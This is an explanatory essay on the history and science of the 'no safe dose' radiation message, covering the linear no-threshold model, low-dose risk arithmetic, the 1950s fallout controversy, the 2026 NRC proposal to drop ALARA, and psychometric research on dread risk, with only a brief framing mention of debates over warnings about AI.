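# "No safe dose", dread and radiophobia: how a message about radiation risk shaped public fear, and what it can say about warnings on AI

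## What "no safe dose" means: radiation dose, cancer risk and the linear no-threshold model

"No safe dose" is shorthand for the message, which scientists and governments have given the public since the 1950s, that any exposure to ionising radiation, however small, may carry some risk of cancer. A report by American geneticists brought it to a mass audience in 1956, and it has accompanied nuclear power ever since. After the reactor accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, fear of radiation did harm of its own, as did some of the measures that governments took against small doses. Some critics blame the message for much of that harm. They often call the fear "radiophobia", a disputed word which implies that the fear is out of proportion to the dose. Others reply that the public had good reasons for concern, including the authorities' secrecy. A similar argument has begun over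 artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers warn of outcomes as bad as human extinction and others worry about how such warnings affect the people who hear them.

Whether the radiation message was wrong, or true and widely misheard, depends on what it means. That takes a little physics and some arithmetic.

### Dose, injury and cancer

Ionising radiation carries enough energy to knock electrons off atoms, and it can break DNA in living cells. X-rays, gamma rays and the particles that radioactive atoms emit are ionising, but radio waves and visible light are not. Physicists measure the energy that tissue absorbs in grays (Gy), and one gray is one joule per kilogram. Some kinds of radiation do more damage per joule than others, and some organs are more vulnerable, so radiation protection uses a dose weighted for both, called the effective dose and measured in sieverts (Sv). Everyday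 doses are usually given in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. American documents use the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert, so 1 mSv is 100 millirem (mrem). For whole-body doses of X-rays or gamma rays, the figures in grays and sieverts are the same.

Everyone is exposed to some radiation, from sources such as rocks, radon gas, cosmic rays and medical scans. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, puts the average American's total dose at about 6.2 mSv a year. A coast-to-coast US flight adds about 0.035 mSv. US law limits the dose a member of the public may receive from a nuclear facility to 1 mSv a year above background, the same figure Japan later chose as its long-term target around Fukushima. The limit for workers is 50 mSv a year.

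Radiation does harm in two ways. A large dose received quickly kills so many cells that organs fail. About 1 Gy to the whole body causes radiation sickness, and about 4 Gy kills roughly half of those who get no treatment. This kind of injury has a threshold, below which the body replaces the cells it loses. Radiation can also cause cancer, for which no threshold is visible. The dose affects the probability that a cancer will appear years later, but not its severity, so a cancer that follows 50 mSv is no milder than one that follows 500 mSv. Specialists call such random effects "stochastic", and the dispute over "no safe dose" is about these effects, mainly cancer.

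### The linear no-threshold model and ALARA

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is the assumption that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose all the way down:

$$R(D) = R_0 + \alpha D$$

Here $R_0$ is a person's risk without the dose, $D$ is the dose and $\alpha$ is the slope. Halving the dose halves the added risk, which reaches zero only at zero dose. In a threshold model, the risk stays at $R_0$ until the dose passes some value. In a third model, hormesis, low doses reduce the risk below $R_0$, so a little radiation would be good for people.

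Much of the evidence for the slope comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom researchers have followed for decades in the Life Span Study. The survivors received their doses all at once, whereas workers and neighbours of nuclear plants receive theirs gradually, which may give cells time to repair the damage. Modellers therefore often divide the slope by a "dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor". The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, divides by two, though the right divisor is a matter of judgement.

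If every millisievert adds the same increment of risk, a dose just under the legal limit is still worse than one well under it. Regulators therefore added a second rule, that facilities keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) explains that the limit sets the maximum and ALARA pushes exposures below it. The idea goes back to ICRP advice of 1959, which said "practicable" instead of "reasonably achievable". LNT gives no dose at which reductions should stop, so the stopping point depends on what counts as reasonable.

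### Three readings of one phrase

People use "no safe dose" for three claims that differ in kind.

"Nobody has shown a threshold" describes the evidence and leaves open whether a threshold exists. In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a proposal to rewrite its radiation rules, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) affirms that there is no scientific consensus on any dose below which cancer risk disappears.

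Regulating as if there were no threshold is a decision about how to act when the risk is uncertain. When the NRC last overhauled its standards in 1991, it acknowledged that science had not firmly established whether cancers occur at very low doses. It adopted LNT anyway "as a policy matter", because it lacked convincing evidence of a threshold.

"Every exposure is dangerous" is a claim about the risk to a particular person, and it is the only one of the three claims that gives that person a reason to be afraid. It does not follow from either of the others, even if LNT is literally true, because under LNT a tiny dose adds only a tiny risk. A physicist can fully accept the model and still take a transatlantic flight without worrying about the radiation. The confusion comes from the word "safe". A regulator explaining a model uses it to mean zero added risk, a standard that cars and staircases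 don't meet either. Most listeners take it to mean "nothing to worry about", so they hear "not safe" as a reason to worry.

The NRC itself now criticizes a version of this slide. People often reduce LNT to the claim that even the lowest dose raises the risk of cancer. The agency calls that claim "technically consistent" with the model but overly simplistic, because the margins of error at low doses include the possibility of no effect.

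### The arithmetic

For the slope, the NRC uses a fatal cancer risk of $5\times10^{-4}$ per rem, or 5% per sievert, which it describes as widely accepted and likely conservative. At that rate, one millisievert adds a risk of $0.05 \times 0.001$, or 1 in 20,000. The other entries in this table are calculated the same way.

| Exposure | Dose (mSv) | Added risk of fatal cancer under LNT |
|---|---|---|
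| US coast-to-coast flight | 0.035 | about 1 in 570,000 |
| One-tenth of a millisievert | 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 |
| One year at the US public limit | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| One year of average US exposure | 6.2 | about 1 in 3,200 |
| One year at the US worker limit | 50 | 1 in 400 |
| Seventy years at the US public limit | 70 | about 1 in 290 |

Regulators quote the last row. Seventy years at the limit of 1 mSv a year add up to 70 mSv, or 0.07 Sv, and $0.05 \times 0.07$ is 0.0035, or 0.35 percentage points. About 20% of Americans die of cancer anyway, so a lifetime at the limit would raise a person's risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%, the NRC's own figure. Few people, if any, receive the full limit every year for life.

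If ten million people each receive 0.1 mSv, each runs an added risk of 1 in 200,000, which amounts to 50 deaths across the group. Both figures follow correctly from the same model and dose, yet a headline with "50 deaths" in it frightens people in a way that "1 in 200,000" does not. The headline leaves out that about two million of those ten million people will die of cancer anyway. Chance alone would move that total up or down by well over a thousand ($\sqrt{10^7 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 1{,}265$), so no study could detect the additional 50.

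In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP advised against calculating cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses across large populations. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) gave similar advice in 2012 for doses at or below natural background. These calculations apply the linear model at doses where nobody can check it. If ten million people each receive 0.1 mSv, any error in the assumed risk per person is also multiplied by ten million, and the true risk at that dose may be zero. The result looks like a count of deaths but depends on an assumption that can't be verified at such doses.

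However, if LNT is true, the 50 deaths are real and matter as much as any others, even though the risk is spread over ten million people. UNSCEAR allows that health authorities may need such projections to compare policies, provided that everyone treats the deaths as notional. That seems right, because the total can help an official choose between two filters, though it is of little use to a parent deciding whether to be frightened.

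### What studies can and cannot detect

Cancer is so common that small additions to it disappear. Suppose that researchers knew the background rate $p$ perfectly, gave $N$ people exactly the same dose and followed every one of them to death. For the extra deaths to stand two standard deviations clear of chance, they would need

$$N\alpha D > 2\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 20% and $\alpha$ at 5% per sievert, that takes about 26,000 people at 100 mSv, 2.6 million at 10 mSv and 256 million at 1 mSv. At 0.1 mSv it takes 26 billion, more than three times the number of people alive. Real studies are even harder, because smoking, diet and wealth also affect cancer rates.

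This fits the ICRP's conclusions about the atomic bomb survivors, whose cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy. At lower doses, random variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect, and at a few tens of millisieverts epidemiology alone generally cannot show whether there is one. The commission concluded that such studies give LNT "considerable, although not decisive" support.

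The most important recent evidence comes from INWORKS, a pooled study of nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Richardson and colleagues published its results on solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph) in the BMJ in 2023. They had dose records for 309,932 workers, of whom 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancer. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval from 27% to 77%. Hardly any workers received a dose close to a gray. For someone who accumulated 20 mGy over a career, the estimated increase is about 1%.

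When the researchers looked only at cumulative doses below 100 mGy, the slope roughly doubled, though with a wider margin of error. A threshold in that range would be expected to flatten it. Leaving out lung cancer changed the overall result only modestly, which makes smoking an unlikely explanation, although the study had no direct record of who smoked. The workers also received their doses slowly, and the usual correction assumes that slow doses have a weaker effect. A crude conversion (52% of a 20% baseline) gives about ten percentage points per sievert, twice the official slope, so the study gives little support to the idea that slow exposure is much less harmful, though it cannot establish the effect of a single millisievert.

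Supporters of a threshold argue partly from biology. Cells constantly repair broken DNA, damaged cells can destroy themselves, and low doses appear to trigger adaptive responses that are left out when risk is extrapolated in a straight line from high doses. Supporters also say that low-dose studies repeatedly find no effect. Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* describes a July 2025 report in which Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, made that argument. The laboratory reviewed decades of health data at annual doses up to 100 mSv and recommended keeping the 50 mSv worker limit but removing all ALARA requirements below it.

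Advocates of hormesis go further. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT, partly because the petitioners believed low doses are beneficial. They wanted a limit of 100 mSv a year for both workers and the public, with no lower limits for children or pregnant women. This would have raised the public limit a hundredfold. Under LNT, seventy years at that limit would add 35 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, so if the petitioners were wrong, the change could kill many people.

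The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021. It found no compelling evidence for hormesis as a basis for regulation and noted that none of the authoritative scientific bodies supported it. Its staff had argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair were totally effective at low doses, or if a single track of radiation could not do any damage. The body's later defences against tumours can fail, and there is no reason to think that they treat a radiation-induced tumour differently from any other. The 2026 proposal also cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. The sample sizes above explain the studies that found no effect, because a study that is too small will not detect an effect even if it exists.

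The evidence supports a narrower claim than either side's slogan. There is good evidence that doses around 100 mSv increase cancer risk, and INWORKS makes an increase plausible some way below that. At one or two millisieverts, nobody knows whether the risk rises at all. If the official slope holds there, the added risk is one in tens of thousands.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 proposal

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses with no duty to reduce exposure below them. The order called LNT flawed and, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), lacking in "sound scientific basis".

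The NRC's answer, published in July 2026, keeps the LNT model but would remove ALARA, the rule built on it, from the agency's regulations. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA from its practice. The NRC found no alternative to LNT that experts agree on and a regulator could use. It considered a pure pass-or-fail limit for cancer risk but rejected it because science supports no threshold on which to base one.

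A "graded approach" would take its place, with specific duties at each dose level. Employers would have to train workers expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year, and individually monitor those expected to receive more than 5 mSv. A plant would not have to do anything further about projected public doses under 0.25 mSv a year. Between 0.25 mSv and the public limit of 1 mSv, it would compare costs with benefits, and could decline any measure that cost more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided (one person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, or 1 mSv to each of ten). The NRC calculates that figure by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the cancer risk per rem. The agency therefore still prices small doses as if there were no threshold, although it wants less emphasis on the lack of one.

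The main dose limits stay the same, but facilities could apply for higher public dose limits case by case. Workers could also exceed the annual limit in one year if their average over several years stayed within bounds.

The NRC argues that "reasonably" had stopped limiting efforts to reduce doses. Inspectors and companies came to expect plants to use any available way to cut the dose, whatever the cost, and many plants were spending well above the agency's own benchmark per unit of dose. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that "the 'reasonable' part got lost." Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, pointed out that ALARA now keeps public doses well under 0.25 mSv and doubted that they would stay there without it. The current objective for radioactive waste water is 0.03 mSv a year. David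 Richardson, who led the INWORKS analysis, objected to the worker limit itself. On the linear model, a career at 50 mSv every year would add about 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer, far more than US agencies usually tolerate from carcinogens at work.

The proposal is not a scientific finding against "no safe dose". In 2021 the NRC defended ALARA against the same complaint about cost, and it now says its description of the rule back then "remains true today". The main change since then is the instruction from the White House, which wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The NRC expects the industry to save only $9.53 million a year, while a single plant can cost more than $30 billion.

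The NRC accepted public comments on the proposal until 31 August 2026 and must answer what its officials called "significant, relevant comments" before it can issue a final rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. In July the agency expected to finish the rule within months. On 22 October it completed a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactors, which *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. As of mid-November 2026, the radiation rule still appeared to be a proposal, with ALARA in force at the plants the NRC licenses.

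## Bomb-test fallout and the spread of the message in the 1950s

Before the Second World War, the experts who set radiation limits assumed that there was a safe dose. They borrowed the idea from industrial chemistry, where the body can usually deal with a small amount of a poison. Their first benchmark was the exposure that reddened white skin, according to *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025). In 1936 the US National Bureau of Standards published a "tolerance dose" for workers of 0.1 roentgen a day, which is roughly 1 mSv for X-rays and gamma rays. A worker could therefore receive in a day about as much radiation as an American nuclear plant may now give a member of the public in a year.

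Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, had already found a reason to doubt that any dose was safe. In 1927 he showed that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies and concluded that the number of mutations was proportional to the dose. Unlike a burn, which heals, a mutation in a sperm or egg cell can pass to every later generation. Muller's doses would have killed a person, and Mc Laughlin (2024), in *Should the current radiation protection paradigm and its recommendations be modified*, calls extending this proportional relationship to doses below 100 mSv highly speculative. Later fly experiments found the same relationship down to about 25 roentgens (250 mSv), still far more than anyone would get from distant bomb tests.

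In 1946, the year Muller won a Nobel Prize, the American committee on radiation limits began using "permissible dose" instead of "tolerance dose". Lindee and colleagues read the change as a quiet admission that nobody could certify any dose as safe. Hardly anyone outside the field had a reason to care until 1954.

### Castle Bravo and the official reassurances

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive debris, or fallout, came down on 236 Marshall Islanders, a small American weather crew and a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 of the boat's crew developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The Japanese press gave the story enormous attention. On 2 April Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear tests.

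The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both developing American nuclear weapons and protecting the public from them. On 31 March 1954 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, declared that radiation from the tests was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way". The AEC gave more detail eleven months later in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (1955). It reported that Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that survival there might have depended on shelter or prompt evacuation. But it said that all the tests so far, including the Soviet and British ones, had given the average American resident about a tenth of a roentgen, as much as one chest X-ray. It also said that strontium-90, a radioactive element that behaves like calcium and settles in bone, would have to increase many thousand times before anyone noticed an effect. The commission did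 concede "a certain element of risk", which it compared to that of transporting petrol by road.

The dose estimates were reasonable for the time, but Strauss concluded from them that the small doses did no harm at all. That assumed a threshold below which radiation is harmless, which nobody had demonstrated. Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), attacked this conclusion in June 1954. He told a scientific meeting that mutations rise in proportion to dose, that there was "almost certainly no threshold" and that the effects of successive doses add up (Caron, 2003, *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*). Sturtevant was not campaigning against the tests. He allowed that they might be worth the risk, but he wanted the government to admit that the risk existed.

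The AEC dismissed such criticism as "emotionalism". In 1955 it kept Muller from speaking at an international conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, on the grounds that his paper mentioned Hiroshima. Muller sat in the audience during the genetics session, and the other delegates gave him a standing ovation.

### What the geneticists said in 1956

By then the tests had worried enough people that the National Academy of Sciences appointed a group to study the Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation (BEAR). The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the study, according to a history from the National Academies Press. The group's genetics panel, whose members included Muller and Sturtevant, reported in June 1956.

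The panel concluded that only a dose of zero was genetically harmless, because any dose can cause some mutations and nearly all detectable mutations are harmful. The damage depended on the total dose a parent's reproductive organs received before a child's conception, however slowly it arrived. These conclusions concerned descendants, and the panel did not estimate cancer risk.

One of its examples shows why small doses were so hard to discuss. If 10,000 people each received 200 roentgens, perhaps 100 of their children would be handicapped as a result, and a statistical study could establish the cause. If every American received one roentgen, several thousand of the next 100 million children would be handicapped, but they would be "lost in the crowd".

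The panel also put fallout in proportion. Over thirty years, it estimated, the average American received these doses:

| Source | Dose over 30 years (roentgens) | Approximate dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural background | 4.3 | 43 |
| Medical X-rays | 3 | 30 |
| Fallout, if tests continued at the same rate | 0.1 (possibly 0.02 to 0.5) | 1 |

Doctors were therefore giving Americans about thirty times as much radiation as the bomb tests were. The panel urged doctors to cut every exposure they could without harming patients. It also recommended that the population receive an average of no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources by age 30, a limit it called "not harmless, mind you, but reasonable". It warned readers against thinking that lower doses were "all right" and against expecting sudden disaster above the limit.

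Little of this balance reached the newspapers. In a draft press release for 13 June, the National Academy of Sciences (1956) warned that radiation from any source, even medical X-rays and the natural environment, "is harmful to life". The panel's own phrase was "genetically undesirable", which is narrower and milder.

The government's response was mixed. In July the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) told Harold Stassen, the president's adviser on disarmament, that the Academy's report and a similar British one were "competent, well written". Strauss enclosed a critique, which began by advising the reader to consider the backgrounds of the scientists involved. By late August, the State Department's *Critique of the Report of the National Academy of Sciences* (1956) had gone to every American embassy.

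Some of the panel's science has not held up. In 1958 William Russell, himself a member, reported that mice irradiated slowly had fewer mutations than mice given the same dose quickly, so the dose rate mattered as well as the total. Studies of the children of atomic bomb survivors have not demonstrated an increase in inherited disease either, and the lasting case against small doses was based on cancer instead.

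### Lewis's estimate and Pauling's death counts

Edward Lewis, another Caltech geneticist, made that case in Science in May 1957. He compared leukaemia rates in four groups: survivors of the atomic bombs, patients treated with X-rays for arthritis of the spine, infants irradiated for an enlarged thymus, and American radiologists. In each group, every rad (about one roentgen) received added roughly two cases a year per million people. He saw no evidence of a threshold. Muller had suggested that a mutation in an ordinary body cell could start a cancer, which would explain why leukaemia rose in proportion to dose, as mutations in flies did.

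Lewis told Congress that he had only one small set of data below 100 rem (1,000 mSv). Austin Brues, a biologist at Argonne National Laboratory, argued that the survivors in that set had received at least twice the dose Lewis assumed. A. W. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought the data too weak to establish either a straight line or a threshold. He also noticed that Lewis had described 90% confidence limits as 95% limits. Kimball was right on the evidence available in 1957, but later data from the survivors supported Lewis, extending the straight line for cancer as a whole to much lower doses.

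Asked at the hearings how many Americans would die each year of leukaemia caused by fallout, Lewis answered that it would eventually be about ten. His answer can be reconstructed from a fallout dose of 0.001 roentgen a year, 30 years of accumulation and a population of 170 million:

$$170{,}000{,}000 \times (0.001 \times 30) \times \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10$$

For each American, that is a risk of about 1 in 17 million a year. Lewis called it a minute fraction of the population, "but after all, it does correspond to somebody." He also pointed out that his figures could reassure people, because even a patient who had received a large dose of X-rays was unlikely to get leukaemia.

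The chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate and a colleague of Lewis's, applied the same method to the whole world. In his book No More War! (1958), he estimated that each year of testing at the current rate would cause 8,000 deaths from leukaemia. Extending Lewis's calculation to a world population of 2.9 billion gives about 170, so most of the difference must come from the dose. With Lewis's risk figure, 8,000 deaths a year would require an average dose of about 1.4 roentgens, more than forty times the dose Lewis used. Pauling was writing about strontium-90, which irradiates the marrow from inside the bone, and its dose was much harder to estimate. Lewis thought the total was exaggerated, partly because most of the fallout would stay in the northern hemisphere.

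Even on Pauling's figures, a person's added risk was about 1 in 360,000 a year. Yet he wrote that the nuclear powers were "sacrificing the lives of hundreds of thousands of people now living". He was arguing about a policy, and such a total is useful for judging one. Many of those at risk also lived in countries that had no say in the tests and gained nothing from them.

Willard Libby, the AEC's scientific spokesman, used the same calculation to argue the opposite case. He wrote in April 1957 that living in certain brick houses exposed people to many times more radiation than fallout did. By this time he granted that the risk was not zero, but called it small compared with the danger of falling behind in weapons. *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957), by a Federation of American Scientists committee, tried to reconcile the two camps, arguing that seemingly conflicting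 conclusions about the size of the hazard could still be legitimate.

### From the hearings to the test ban

A congressional committee held eight days of hearings on fallout in May and June 1957. Its summary called the question of whether there was a threshold dose, below which radiation did no harm, "the great unknown". Shields Warren, a pathologist who had run the AEC's biology division, called it "a fair and reasonable assumption" that natural radiation causes some leukaemia, but would not accept it as established. Senator Clinton Anderson then asked whether the official safe level of strontium was also an educated guess. Warren first said no, and then agreed that it was. The Yale biophysicist Ernest Pollard argued that wrongly assuming no threshold would be the less serious mistake. If scientists later found one, "we are not too badly off", but wrongly assuming that a threshold existed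 could lead to deaths.

The press mostly left out that uncertainty and turned a decision to assume the worst about small doses into a statement that every dose was dangerous. The Washington Post ran the headline "All Radiation Held Perilous", and Life told its readers that Lewis had "proved" a direct relationship between radiation and leukaemia.

The campaign against testing grew quickly in 1957. Albert Schweitzer, the medical missionary and Nobel peace laureate, broadcast an appeal from Oslo in April. Pauling started a petition in May, and within months 11,021 scientists in 49 countries had signed it. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded that year, ran full-page newspaper advertisements about strontium-90. In 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure their strontium content, and eventually gathered about 300,000. Their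 first results, published in 1961, showed rising levels in children born in the early 1950s. The survey established that fallout was entering children's bodies, but not that it hurt them. Some journalists made this distinction clear. After the Soviet tests of 1961, Time's *The Atom* reported that most American children had about ten units of strontium-90, compared with a tolerance of fifty.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which limited them to testing underground. France and China did not join, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980, as Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* notes. UNSCEAR later estimated that the average person's annual dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 mSv and then fell by more than 90%. If LNT is right, the treaty prevented many cancers, though nobody can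 ever identify the people who were spared. Critics of testing had also forced the US government to acknowledge a risk that the chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission had denied.

It is less clear how much the message contributed to the treaty. Caron considers Lewis's work a crucial contribution to the debates that led to it. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, examined 42 national opinion polls and concluded that concern over fallout helped start the public debate but played only a "limited role" in public opinion and government decisions. A majority opposed American atmospheric testing in only one of the surveys. In 1961, even before the Soviet Union broke a joint pause in testing, most Americans wanted their own government to resume testing. They did consistently support an agreement that bound both sides.

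Graham also thinks the fallout campaign did some damage. He argues that activists hid the strong support for a negotiated ban by pressing for a halt that the public did not want, and he holds them indirectly responsible for a treaty that was limited rather than comprehensive. That is hard to prove, since disagreements with Moscow over inspection also stood in the way of a full ban. But a campaign built on fallout had an obvious weakness, because governments could satisfy it by moving the explosions underground. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer describes a "full-blown fallout scare" before the treaty and a long decline of interest in nuclear weapons after it. The treaty did not end the message, which by then applied to X-rays and reactors as well as bombs.

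### How much of the fear came from the message?

The Academy commissioned the study behind its 1956 report because people were already worried, and Nehru had called for a halt to tests two years before the report came out. This weakens the claim, made by some critics of LNT, that the public's fear of low doses came from the report. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb, Gallup asked Americans how safe they would feel in their own community in an atomic war. Half said unsafe and 42% said safe. In the larger cities, which were likelier targets, 56% would have felt unsafe, against 44% in rural areas. They were presumably thinking more of blast and fire than of cancer decades later.

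In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart traced images of nuclear disaster through newspapers, films and fiction, and found that the plots were older than nuclear physics. Crease's *Nuclear fear revisited* summarises the pattern, in which a scientist probes forbidden secrets and releases a power he cannot control, as magicians and alchemists did in earlier tales. Weart also believes that much of the fear of reactors is displaced fear of nuclear war. He cites polls and media coverage in which nuclear fear declined after 1986, when US-Soviet relations began to thaw. Regulators had not changed their position on small doses, so the fear should have persisted if the message had been its main cause. But 1986 was also the year of Chernobyl, and Weart's explanation for why fear declined despite the accident (it made the industry more cautious and the anti-nuclear movement less energetic)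 seems more strained.

Old stories about reckless magicians don't fully explain the fear of radiation, either. They fit a mushroom cloud much better than a chest X-ray, but Mc Laughlin observes that some patients fear medical radiation too. He lists several sources of fear: the injuries of the early X-ray era, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the arms race, and LNT, which he thinks amplified the rest. This seems the most plausible account. The bomb made radiation frightening, Bravo showed that it could reach people far from any war, and the message that no dose was safe left them without a level below which they might have stopped worrying.

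We can't tell from the polls how large each share was. Support for testing is a poor measure of fear, because someone could fear fallout but fear the Soviet Union more. To isolate the message's effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same question about small doses before and after June 1956, and preferably also ask whether people had heard of the Academy's report.

### The charge of misconduct

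Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts and a prominent advocate of hormesis, argues that the message was dishonest from the start. The panel had asked its geneticists to estimate how much harm a given dose would do to later generations. In *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* (2015), he accuses the panel of falsifying the record by leaving out estimates that disagreed, to make the experts look more certain than they were. In *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, Calabrese and Giordano (2022) cite letters from four panel members as evidence that a third party wrote the panel's report to the public. Calabrese has also publicised an exchange of letters from 1957. One writer admitted having "a hard time keeping a straight face" when people talked of the tremendous dangers of irradiation, and another said that for the sake of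 genetics research they were "willing to stretch a point when necessary".

The letters are embarrassing, and they are fair evidence that some geneticists welcomed the public's alarm because it might bring them money. The charge of falsification is weaker. The panel published only six estimates, which clustered around five million mutations passed on if every American received 10 roentgens. But it also told readers that the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and that some members did not find the calculation meaningful. It would probably not have printed this if it had wanted to hide its disagreements. The physicist Jan Beyea, who debated Calabrese in the journal Environmental Research, concluded in 2017 that the panel had suppressed no calculations and that the evidence of the time strongly favoured a straight-line relationship between dose and mutations. In 2015 several of Calabrese's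 supporters asked Science to retract the panel's report, without success.

Many historians of the period attribute the distortion to officials rather than geneticists. Lindee and colleagues write that the AEC hid or denied some findings about risk because it thought public "hysteria" would undermine national security. They are not answering Calabrese, and both accounts could be partly true, since geneticists who wanted funding and officials who wanted nuclear weapons each had a reason to slant the evidence.

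Even if Calabrese were right about the panel, much less would follow than he thinks. Sturtevant had publicly said that mutations had no threshold dose two years before the panel reported, and Muller had said so long before that. The panel estimated inherited damage, whereas the modern case for LNT rests largely on cancer in people who were exposed themselves, including the bomb survivors and the nuclear workers in INWORKS. Those data do not depend on what the panel's members wrote to one another in the 1950s.

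## Dread risk: why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls

People's fear of each source of radiation is far from proportional to the dose it gives them. It would be proportional if they took the no-safe-dose message literally. In the late 1970s, psychologists in Oregon asked several groups to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd. A panel of experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh.

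Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists, published these rankings in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in Science. Students also put nuclear power first, while a club of business and professional people put it eighth. The experts were only fifteen people from a range of professions who worked in risk assessment, so their ranking is weak evidence of what experts in general think. But the gap has lasted. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that most radiation experts consider nuclear power and nuclear waste less risky than the public does, and consider X-rays and radon riskier.

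In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared the risk judgements with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which they had for 25 of the thirty items. Expert judgements followed the death tolls so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's judgements followed them only moderately. League members and students guessed that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, so a belief that it usually killed a lot of people does not seem to explain their fear of it.

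Respondents worried about a disastrous year. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year turned out to be one, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the US government's main assessment at the time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against such an accident in the next year at about two million to one, assuming a hundred reactors were running. Prompt deaths exclude deaths from cancers that appear years later, which are the deaths the no-safe-dose message is about, so this comparison makes the public's estimates look further off than they were.

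### How the psychometric paradigm works

The psychologists wanted to know what people counted as risk besides deaths. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two co-authors first used their full method, now called the psychometric paradigm, in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), which studied attitudes to the thirty items. Researchers have since used it on subjects as varied as bird flu, genetically modified food and AI.

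The researchers begin with a list of hazards, which in 1978 included swimming, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. Participants score the overall risk of each one, giving the least risky item 10, an item that seems twice as risky 20, and so on without an upper limit. In 1978, a separate group judged only the benefits.

Participants then rate every hazard on nine seven-point scales. These cover whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether the harm is immediate or delayed, how well those exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether a careful person can avoid the harm, and whether the risk is new. They also cover whether the risk kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people have learned to live with it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely it is to be fatal if something goes wrong.

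Next, the researchers average the answers across participants. This reduces thousands of ratings to a table with thirty rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each scale. Many of the columns rise and fall together. For instance, people tend to think that the risks they run voluntarily are also ones they understand and can control. Factor analysis uses this overlap to replace the nine columns with a smaller number of underlying scores, or factors. With two factors, it approximates the average rating of hazard $i$ on scale $j$, after standardising, as

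$$z_{ij} \approx f_{i1}\lambda_{1j} + f_{i2}\lambda_{2j}$$

Here $f_{i1}$ and $f_{i2}$ are the hazard's scores on the two factors. The $\lambda$s, called loadings, measure how strongly each scale is associated with each factor. In 1978 two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the table, so the researchers lost fairly little information by plotting each hazard as a point on a two-dimensional map.

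Researchers name each factor by looking at which scales load heavily on it. The 1978 labels were "technological risk" and "severity", and the familiar names came later. For his 1987 article, Slovic used a larger study with 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. One axis, dread risk, grouped hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly distributed. The other, unknown risk, grouped those they saw as unobservable, new, delayed in effect and poorly understood. Reactor accidents, radioactive waste and weapons fallout all scored high on both. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, while unknown risk mattered much less to either judgement.

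Fischhoff and colleagues published their ratings the year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so the accident can't have created the dread they measured.

### X-rays, radon and the same message

The geneticists' 1956 report applied the no-safe-dose message to X-rays as well as fallout. If the message were enough to produce dread, X-rays should have become at least as frightening as reactors.

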